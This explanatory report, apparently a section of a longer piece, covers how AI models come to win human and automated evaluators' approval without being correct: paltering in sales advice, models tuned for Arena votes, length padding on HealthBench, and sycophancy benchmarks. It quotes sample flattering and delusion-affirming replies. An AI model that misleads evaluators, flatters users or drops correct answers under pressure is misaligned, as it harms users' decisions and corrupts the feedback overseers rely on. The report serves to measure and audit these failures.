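The index runs from 0, when claims follow beliefs exactly, to 1, when the two are unrelated. An honest mistake does not raise it, because a model that states a false belief is still reporting what it believes. Training raised the index by 0.285. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the index needs to be read together with the direction of the correlation. The probabilities are also only a rough guide to what a model represents internally.

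Some kinds of misleading language led to worse purchases than others. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Buying nothing scored 0. With the other kinds of language held constant, paltering lowered the score by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Unverified claims lowered it by a little over 0.5 both times, while empty rhetoric and weasel words did no measurable harm after training. A combined count of all four could therefore rise because of empty rhetoric and weasel words alone, or stay level while paltering replaced them.

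These results come from models trained for a narrow purpose on simulated feedback, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a general assistant. But people responded much as the simulated customers had. In an experiment with 200 participants, Liang and colleagues compared an assistant trained on immediate satisfaction with one trained on ratings that took the outcome of the purchase into account. Participants rated the two almost equally at the end of the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, but their purchases scored −0.16 on average with the first and 0.43 with the second.

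## Following the approval gap from release to release

Wen and colleagues compared a model with itself before and after one round of training. To learn whether the approval gap is growing, researchers would have to repeat that measurement on each release. They would need to use the same tasks with checkable answers, give evaluators with similar skills the same incentives and time, and record both whether evaluators approved each answer and whether it was correct.

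No AI company or outside group appears to publish a series tracking the approval gap from release to release. The nearest match is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which compares automated software tests with the judgement of software maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

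Here the gap is reversed, with approval below the test result. These evaluators were experts who wanted more from a change than a passing test. Detecting manipulation would require measuring how often maintainers accept changes that fail the tests, separately for each generation of agents.

### How Arena's ratings work

Preference leaderboards offer much longer series. Visitors to Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, can vote for either of the two answers they see, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The operators turn the votes into ratings with the same equation that reward models use, on a different scale:

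probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests. Like a reward model's scores, the ratings don't measure correctness, and they don't record disapproval even when a voter chooses "both are bad". *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fitted its ratings in the same way as Arena, counted that vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent answers. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in criticising free votes, describes a visitor who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one, although the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area.

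In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena's operators Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to correct for style by adding four features to the rating equation: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Fitting the equation estimates how much each feature sways votes and rates the models as if their answers had matched in style. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena has shown the corrected ratings by default since May 2025.

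The correction can remove too much or too little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are longer because they explain their reasoning, which may also make them better, and the fit cannot separate these answers from padded ones. The correction also misses any appeal outside its fixed list of four features, so it would miss a shift by developers from long answers to warm ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors.

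### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417. Small print in the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid this.

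When the operators added the public version, it came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists the model as 15th of 101 at release on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable. Still, two versions released under one name can differ greatly in how much people like them. It is unknown how much of the experimental version's appeal came from misleading answers, because the voting included no check of whether the answers were right.

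Meta had also tried many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Arena contests and found 27 private Meta variants in the weeks before the Llama 4 launch. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers argue that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will overstate how good its model is, because the best score is usually partly luck. To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

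LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that those two scores are within each other's margin of error, about 20 points. This is correct, and by the rating formula a 17-point lead means winning only 52% of contests. LMArena also objects to a simulation in the paper, which puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. As LMArena says, the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It promised that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

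This answers the complaint about luck but not the concern about evaluator manipulation. LMArena considers private testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But if confident mistakes sway voters, a developer can use private testing to select for those mistakes, and fresh votes will confirm the rating.

When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model. The result is therefore evidence about an AI judge's approval, and human voters might have responded differently.

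### Preference ranks and benchmark scores in 2026

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds an index of model capability from benchmark results. The index has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but only 0.70 with Arena's ranking across 69 (the paper prints it as −0.70 because the best model has rank one). Human and AI evaluators also disagree. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), rankings produced by a model judge had a Kendall correlation of 0.43 to 0.54 with Arena's human ranking, which means the two rankings put roughly 71–77% of model pairs in the same order.

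These figures show that approval and verified scores measure different things, but not whether the gap between them is growing. A correlation across models could stay at 0.70 for years while every developer's wrong answers became more convincing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that head-to-head results between related versions can be miscalibrated, which is a further problem when comparing a release with its successor on Arena.

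Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring change. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants in blind votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it. NVIDIA's own assistant, built on the same base model, took part in both rounds unchanged, so it served as a fixed point of comparison.

In the first round, preference and benchmark progress correlated at 0.73. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and the assistant with the best score on a mathematics competition ranked eighth of ten with voters. After the retraining, eight of the ten assistants had gained on NVIDIA's in ratings corrected for style, and the median change across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark results barely moved, with the median assistant closing another 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's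 assistant. The correlation between the changes in preference and in benchmark scores was −0.19, too small to distinguish from chance with only ten assistants.

This is consistent with training on votes mainly improving appearance, but other explanations fit too. The assistant with the biggest gain, 172 points, also increased its median answer from 61 to 508 tokens, and its earlier answers may have been too short to help. Another assistant gained 68 points with voters while its benchmark progress fell by 18 points, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring software could read. The votes and benchmark scores were based on different answers to different questions, so the results cannot show whether people approved more mistakes.

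### How answer length moved HealthBench scores

OpenAI publishes scores for successive releases on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. As The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes, 262 doctors helped to create 5,000 scenarios with some 48,000 marking criteria, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company therefore began to report scores adjusted for length, with a rate estimated by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity:

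adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The table combines the recomputed scores from that document with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Release | Raw score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
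| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the length-adjusted score fell by 6.8 points, although the raw score rose by 1.1. Answers grew by 1,318 characters, which at OpenAI's rate should alone have added 7.9 points. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score dropped by 2.8 points, but the adjusted score rose by 0.5 because answers became shorter. Judged by raw score, OpenAI's models appear to have become worse at health questions over the whole series, while the adjusted score is almost flat. OpenAI also considers the test close to the point where differences between its best models are mostly noise.

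OpenAI introduced the correction three releases after GPT-5.1, too late for it to serve as a warning about that model. The fall of 6.8 points is also not an exact measure of padding, because some of the extra text may have contained useful medical information and the correction applies the same rate to every character.

A score like this is only an analogue of evaluators' approval. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against criteria that doctors wrote, whereas a patient or a hurried clinician decides whether to trust it from an overall impression. A longer answer may meet more criteria without convincing anyone of anything false. The rubric also combines accuracy with completeness and communication, and without a second, independent verdict on each answer, we can't calculate false approvals. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number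 of citations, but the HealthBench figures don't measure how much such cues raise people's approval of wrong answers.

### A repeatable audit

An outside auditor could measure the approval gap directly by extending Wen and colleagues' experiment. The auditor would keep a sealed set of perhaps 1,000 tasks with known answers or hidden software tests, and give it to every release under the same settings. One group of evaluators would spend a few minutes judging each answer. A second group with the same qualifications would have half an hour per answer and access to sources. Neither group would know which model had written an answer, and no evaluator would see the same question twice.

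The approval gap is the short-time group's false approval rate minus the long-time group's. It shows how often mistakes get past people only because they are in a hurry. Four invented releases illustrate how to read it.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C | Release D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, short time | 40% | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong answers approved, long time | 15% | 16% | 27% | 50% |
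| Difference | 25 points | 36 points | 25 points | 10 points |

Release B's mistakes fool hurried evaluators more often than A's do, but careful evaluators still catch them. This is expected when training has made answers look better to hurried evaluators. With release C, both groups miss more mistakes, perhaps because the remaining ones are on harder questions. Release D has the smallest difference between the groups but is the most worrying of the four, because even evaluators who check for half an hour miss its mistakes. The auditor should therefore publish each group's approval rate for wrong answers beside the difference, along with its approval rate for correct answers.

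Comparisons between two releases should use questions that both answered wrongly, as Wen and colleagues did. A model that is right 80% of the time gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its predecessor will have missed only some of those, so the question set has to be large or hard. The evaluators also need correct answers to judge, or they would learn to reject everything. Judging 200 wrong and 200 correct answers would take about 20 hours at three minutes per answer and 200 hours at 30 minutes. The human part of Wen and colleagues' study took 150 hours, so any large developer could do this.

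Keeping the tasks secret is harder. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving a model through their own systems can collect every prompt that Arena sends to it, and the same would apply to an audit. The auditor would need the company to agree not to keep the prompts, or would have to replace some of the tasks each time. Secrecy also requires everyone to trust the auditor, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines for private evaluations in general. Publishing retired tasks, with the answers and verdicts, would let outsiders check the auditor's work.

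Each round should include some stored answers from earlier releases, because people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that Arena visitors judged unchanged models more harshly over time. The auditor should also publish the result of every version tested, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Arena.

The two groups would also let the auditor include questions that have no known answer, such as requests for advice. The auditor could not calculate a false approval rate for these questions, but could still report how far approval falls when evaluators have time to look closely.

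## What a sycophancy rate measures

Measuring the approval gap takes many hours of evaluators' time because somebody has to judge every answer. Testing for sycophancy takes less of their time. A researcher writes the user's side of a conversation, collects the model's replies and has a grader model label them. But researchers use "sycophancy" for at least five behaviours, each with its own formula. The prompts in this table are invented.

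| Behaviour | Typical measure | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a stated opinion | Share of replies supporting a view when the user holds it, minus the share when the user gives no view | "I think schools should abolish homework. What's your view?" |
| Abandoning a correct answer | Correct answers the model drops after pushback, divided by correct answers challenged | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
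| Excess praise | Average mark for work the user claims, minus the average mark for the same work under someone else's name | "I wrote this poem. How good is it out of 10?" |
| Endorsing conduct (social sycophancy) | Share of the model's replies that endorse what the user did, minus the share of human replies that do | "Was I wrong to read my sister's diary?" |
| Going along with delusions | Replies that accept a delusional claim, divided by all replies to such claims | "Car alarms keep sending me messages. What do they mean?" |

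One reply can show several kinds of sycophancy at once. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that calls the user brilliant and agrees on 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so that they don't mistake ignorance for deference.

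Vennemeyer and colleagues count exaggerated praise whether or not the user has earned it. Tim Duffy's *Syco-bench* comes closer to measuring excess praise by comparing how a model treats an idea when the user claims it as their own and when the user credits someone else. It also tests for mirroring the user's position, siding with the user against a friend, and accepting delusions.

Delusions may take a long conversation to develop, so Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* quotes GPT-4o reassuring this user: "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." Higher scores mean safer behaviour. GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

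### Changing an answer under pushback

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. They challenged every answer, arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the correct one if it had been wrong. The challenges came in four strengths, from a simple contradiction to one with a citation and abstract that a small Llama model had written.

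The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, moving from wrong to right in 43.52% and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Fanous and colleagues call the first kind of change "progressive" sycophancy and the second "regressive". Sycophancy is an odd name for accepting a correction, but the term can be defended because the model might have given way to any challenge, including a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. Some of the moves from wrong to right may fail that standard, because bare contradictions produced more of them than challenges with citations did. But a bare contradiction may also lead a model to recheck its algebra and find the mistake.

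Both percentages are shares of all 15,345 challenges that Fanous and colleagues analysed, so they depend on how often the model was right to begin with. If two releases each dropped 20% of their correct answers and 80% of their wrong ones when challenged, their percentages would still differ if the second release was right more often before the challenge.

| Correct before the challenge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | All changes |
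|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The second release looks about half as sycophantic as the first if all changed answers are counted, but nearly twice as sycophantic if only changes from right to wrong are counted, even though both releases respond to pressure in the same way. Comparisons between generations should therefore use the share of challenged correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, and the share of challenged wrong answers that it changes to correct ones.

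A low rate of changed answers can also mean that the model is stubborn. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) measures "correction selectivity", a model's ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. In practice, willingness to accept correct suggestions is hard to separate from willingness to accept wrong ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested models on questions where the user's suggested answer was right half the time, and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept reliable corrections.

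### Conflicting rankings

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured social sycophancy in 11 models. The test material included 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters had behaved badly. One had deceived a girlfriend of two years by pretending to be broke and unemployed, and GPT-4o replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". On the requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of human replies.

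Gemini was the least sycophantic model overall on the benchmark that includes the forum posts. On those posts, it validated users about as often as human commenters did, while GPT-4o did so 76 percentage points more often than the commenters. Yet Gemini had the highest total sycophancy rate in SycEval, at 62.47%. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) cite this reversal as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours.

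The two studies do measure different behaviours, but the reversal in Gemini's ranking is weaker evidence of this than it looks. SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of Gemini's total in SycEval also comes from moves from wrong to right (53.22% of cases). It moved from right to wrong in only 9.25% of cases, less than ChatGPT-4o (14.40%) or Claude Sonnet (18.31%). If only these harmful changes are counted in SycEval, Gemini ranks as the least sycophantic model in both studies. The 9.25% may still make Gemini look better than it is, because most moves from right to wrong happened on medical questions, which account for 475 of Gemini's 2,039 changed answers but 1,735 of ChatGPT-4o's 3,825.

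Comparisons within a single benchmark are more convincing because the models are the same throughout. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the least evasive of the 11 models when people asked for advice, but the most likely to accept a user's unfounded assumptions. Scores on the four parts of Syco-bench correlate only weakly across the models Duffy tested. Duffy says each part may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or some parts may not measure sycophancy at all.

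### One trait or several

Psychologists face a similar question with personality tests, and they approach it by checking which items rise and fall together. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did this with 877 people, who read other users' conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. The final scale has eight items in three groups:

- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint;
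- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery;
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

The groups are distinct but related, and a single common factor accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in total scores, so people seem to form a general impression of a chatbot as sycophantic. But Rehani and colleagues instructed their chatbots either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user. These instructions pushed several traits in the same direction at once, which ordinary training does not necessarily do.

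The three groups also relate differently to trust. Obsequiousness had a correlation of about −0.3 with trust in the chatbot, excitement about +0.25, and uncritical agreement almost none. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more trusted by replacing obsequiousness with excitement, without changing its total score. However, the raters were bystanders, and people may be more forgiving of flattery directed at them.

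Studies of models' internal workings suggest that sycophancy has several mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate patterns of internal activity for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Adding or subtracting one pattern changed the corresponding behaviour but barely affected the others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users' false claims in two small models, and found no consistent effect on overpraising work or endorsing conduct. Fixing one kind of sycophancy may not fix the others, so developers should report each kind separately.

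Experts don't agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, agreement between individual raters was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dropping a correct answer after pushback got the highest average rating, while experts were close to neutral on subtler ways of pleasing a person, such as a deferential tone.

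In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field because none of the tests they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. They suggest that researchers who don't measure this use the term "agreeableness bias" instead. The criticism is fair as a point about terminology, and the Social Sycophancy Scale partly addresses it. But people's perceptions can mislead when the aim is to detect evaluator manipulation, because the flattery that users fail to notice is the kind most likely to affect their ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and half of them noticed no difference.

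### How much agreement is right

A good assistant agrees when a user says that Paris is the capital of France, so a rate of agreement means little without a baseline for how much agreement is appropriate. On factual questions, a tester can set the baseline by checking users' claims. Advice and moral questions often can't be checked this way, and users differ about what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who worried that constant validation encouraged bad decisions, and others who valued it as emotional support.

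Cheng and colleagues used human replies as the baseline where they had them:

social sycophancy = share of the model's replies that affirm the user − share of human replies that do

A score of zero means that the model affirms users as often as people do. But those people include Reddit commenters, who can be harsh, so part of the score may reflect a difference in manners. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's judgements reflect mainly Western and American norms. They had no human replies for 3,777 statements with a built-in assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", so they assumed that a good model would accept the assumption in half of them. Models accepted it in 86%, which gives a score of 36 points. They also report the score against a baseline of zero, which is 86 points.

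Another test presents both sides of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. On average, models did so in 48% of cases. The test requires a model to give consistent verdicts, but not to share the forum's values. It is still imperfect, because in some quarrels neither person is at fault, and a model given only one account may reasonably accept it each time.

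Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use the model's own judgement as the baseline. They ask it for a probability three times, giving no opinion, then a third party's opinion, then the user's:

sycophantic shift = estimate after the user's opinion − estimate after a third party's opinion

Suppose a model puts the chance that an action is socially acceptable at 60%, raises it to 70% when someone else approves of the action, and to 85% when the user does. The 10-point rise is the weight the model gives to anyone's opinion, since an opinion is some evidence. The additional 15 points for the user's opinion are sycophancy. The result depends on who the third party is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models followed users more than a neutral third party but less than an expert, so the same deference to the user would give a negative score if the third party were an expert.

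### The same context for every model

A more direct solution is to decide in advance which claims deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this at Meta with 3,298 messages, each containing a claim labelled by how well the evidence supports it. Every model receives the same message after the same pre-written context and replies once. A grader model then flags the reply if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader agreed with people's judgements on about 92% of test cases. Because the conversation is fixed, differences in scores come from the replies, whereas in a live conversation one model might have steered the user in a different direction. However, the test misses any flattery that builds up as user and model respond to each other.

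Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this design to study personalisation, in which an assistant receives information about its user. They tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile matching the person in the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate slightly. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched the messages, so real users' profiles would probably have less effect. Still, adding a memory feature could make a release more sycophantic even if the model is unchanged.

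The same grader was used to check whether human feedback rewards agreement. The measure was how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | All claims | Invalid claims on moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
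| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. But the preference is strong when Arena users make invalid claims about morals or relationships. It seems to depend a great deal on who gives the feedback and what instructions they receive.

AI judges can also add pressure toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.93% with the suppressing ones. They had chosen these values as likely to encourage sycophancy,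 and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a badly written rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

Their method does not cover advice, taste or values where no reference answer exists. Those questions still need one of the imperfect baselines.

### When flattery counts as evaluator manipulation

Sycophancy manipulates an evaluator if the person it pleases supplies a rating that developers use, and rates the answer higher because of the sycophancy. Arena meets the first condition, since its visitors write the prompts and vote on the answers. Somebody who asks whether they were right to read a partner's messages may get one answer that excuses them and one that criticizes them, and they vote for the one they prefer. The 23.4-point margin is consistent with manipulation but doesn't prove it, because the two answers usually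 came from different models and may have differed in other ways that voters liked.

When the rating comes from a source other than the person being flattered, such as hidden software tests, flattery may be only a flaw in style. It is still worth removing because it may annoy people or make them overconfident, but it doesn't corrupt the training signal.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether models adjust to their audience by telling each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the model by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that models defer out of habit rather than as a calculated appeal to their audience. However, both prompts also said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, which may have removed the reason to please anyone. Habitual deference still counts as evaluator manipulation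 if users' ratings reward it.

A developer could test whether praise raises users' ratings by writing two replies with the same advice, one with praise and one without, and having both the user and a bystander with no stake rate them. If the praise raises the user's rating but not the bystander's, the developer should correct for this before training on users' ratings of advice about their own work or conduct.

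## Sycophancy rates across model releases

Few researchers have given the same sycophancy test to a long series of models. In the widest comparison, which covers 54 models from eight companies, sycophancy rates are roughly flat from 2024 onwards. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, rates rose sharply and then fell, while OpenAI and Anthropic report that newer models are less sycophantic. These results concern somewhat different behaviours, and most compare only two or three releases or generations.

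### The same 60 messages for 54 models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measures one-sided advice using 30 decision problems from economics experiments, such as how much to invest in a stock fund or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each problem has two opening messages, written for users leaning in opposite directions. In one message for the giving problem, the user explains the rules and adds that they are leaning towards sending a substantial amount.

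Every model received these 60 messages with the same standing instructions, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the grader model, identified the arguments in each first reply. The score is the share that supported the user:

supporting share = arguments for the user's leaning / all arguments in the reply

A model that ignored the user's leaning would average about 50%, even if it always favoured the same option. For example, if it gave every user three arguments for generosity and one against, it would score 75% with a user who leaned towards generosity and 25% with a user who leaned against it.

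All 54 models had average sycophancy rates above 50%. The first few released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. The fitted trend has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Separate ratings of how much the models agreed with users and flattered them showed no significant trend either.

This result can't rule out a rise, but it suggests that any rise has been slow. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that, at the fitted rate, models would need another 10.1 years to match a chatbot the researchers had instructed to support the user.

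Conlon and Schwardmann's scoring may also have obscured the trend. The grader found no arguments on either side in 24.4% of cases, perhaps because two sentences leave little room for them, and the researchers scored these cases as 50%. If the supporting share in the remaining replies rose from 60% to 70%, the overall average would rise only from 57.6% to 65.1%. The average could also rise without replies becoming more one-sided if newer models gave arguments more often.

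The main strength of this series is that the messages, instructions and grader were the same for every model. But the fitted line pools eight companies, so a rise at one could cancel out a fall at another. Because each model replied only once, the test would also miss a model that starts out balanced and gives way when the user objects.

### What one-sided advice did to people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in March 2026 with 1,510 people in the United States, who each worked through ten of the 30 problems. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary assistant, or talked with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. On average, 62% of the ordinary assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with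 77% for the more sycophantic one.

Among people who decided alone, the two groups leaning opposite ways ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant narrowed this difference by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each group moving roughly 0.1 towards the other. The more sycophantic assistant left the difference almost unchanged, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the groups further apart.

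This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions things the user has overlooked. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The content of the advice also mattered more than its tone, since the supporting share predicted the effect on choices better than ratings of agreement or flattery did. This is a good reason to track the supporting share across releases, as well as how often a model compliments users.

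The more sycophantic assistant made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did but improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not significant in every analysis. Evaluators who become more certain without becoming more accurate are likely to miss more mistakes.

On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but they are evidence against the idea that more sycophancy always raises ratings. The additional sycophancy would not count as evaluator manipulation in this setting, because it didn't raise approval.

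The result may not apply to more personal questions, such as those on which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects when someone's identity or ego is at stake, and deciding how much to save is very different from asking who was right in a quarrel.

### Three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Each model received 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, including false premises, requests to approve bad behaviour and demands for praise. Keough ran every prompt three times, once with no added instruction, once with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and once with a longer procedure for checking claims before answering.

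This produced 8,830 answers, including some repeats. The main grader, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored each answer three times for sycophancy, from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

| Generation | Mean, all answers | Mean, no added instruction | Flash model only, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

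The last column includes only Flash models because generation 2.0 had no Pro model and the 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the 2.5 Flash. With only Flash models, the rise is 0.28 points instead of 0.40, but the overall pattern is the same.

Keough describes the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 as a small effect, using a measure called Cliff's delta. Imagine drawing one answer at random from each generation:

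Cliff's delta = chance that the 2.5 answer scores higher − chance that it scores lower

The value was 0.19, as it would be if, for example, the 2.5 answer scored higher in 34% of draws, lower in 15% and the same in 51%. Ties are common because 68% of all answers in the audit received the lowest possible score.

Pooling the answers also makes the change look smaller, because two-thirds of them came with an instruction that discouraged sycophancy. Without such an instruction, the mean score rose by 0.74 points, or 39%. The increase was especially large for demands for praise, where Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 2.77 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15.

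The short instruction cut mean sycophancy across all eight models from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger effect than the change of generation. A developer who changed the standing instructions between two tests could easily hide a rise in the underlying model's sycophancy, or create the appearance of one.

### Why pass rates missed most of the variation

Keough also gave each answer a pass or a fail. The grader separately scored how far the model had refused or complied with the request, and an answer failed if at least two of the three votes were for compliance. The pass-or-fail result accounted for only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores.

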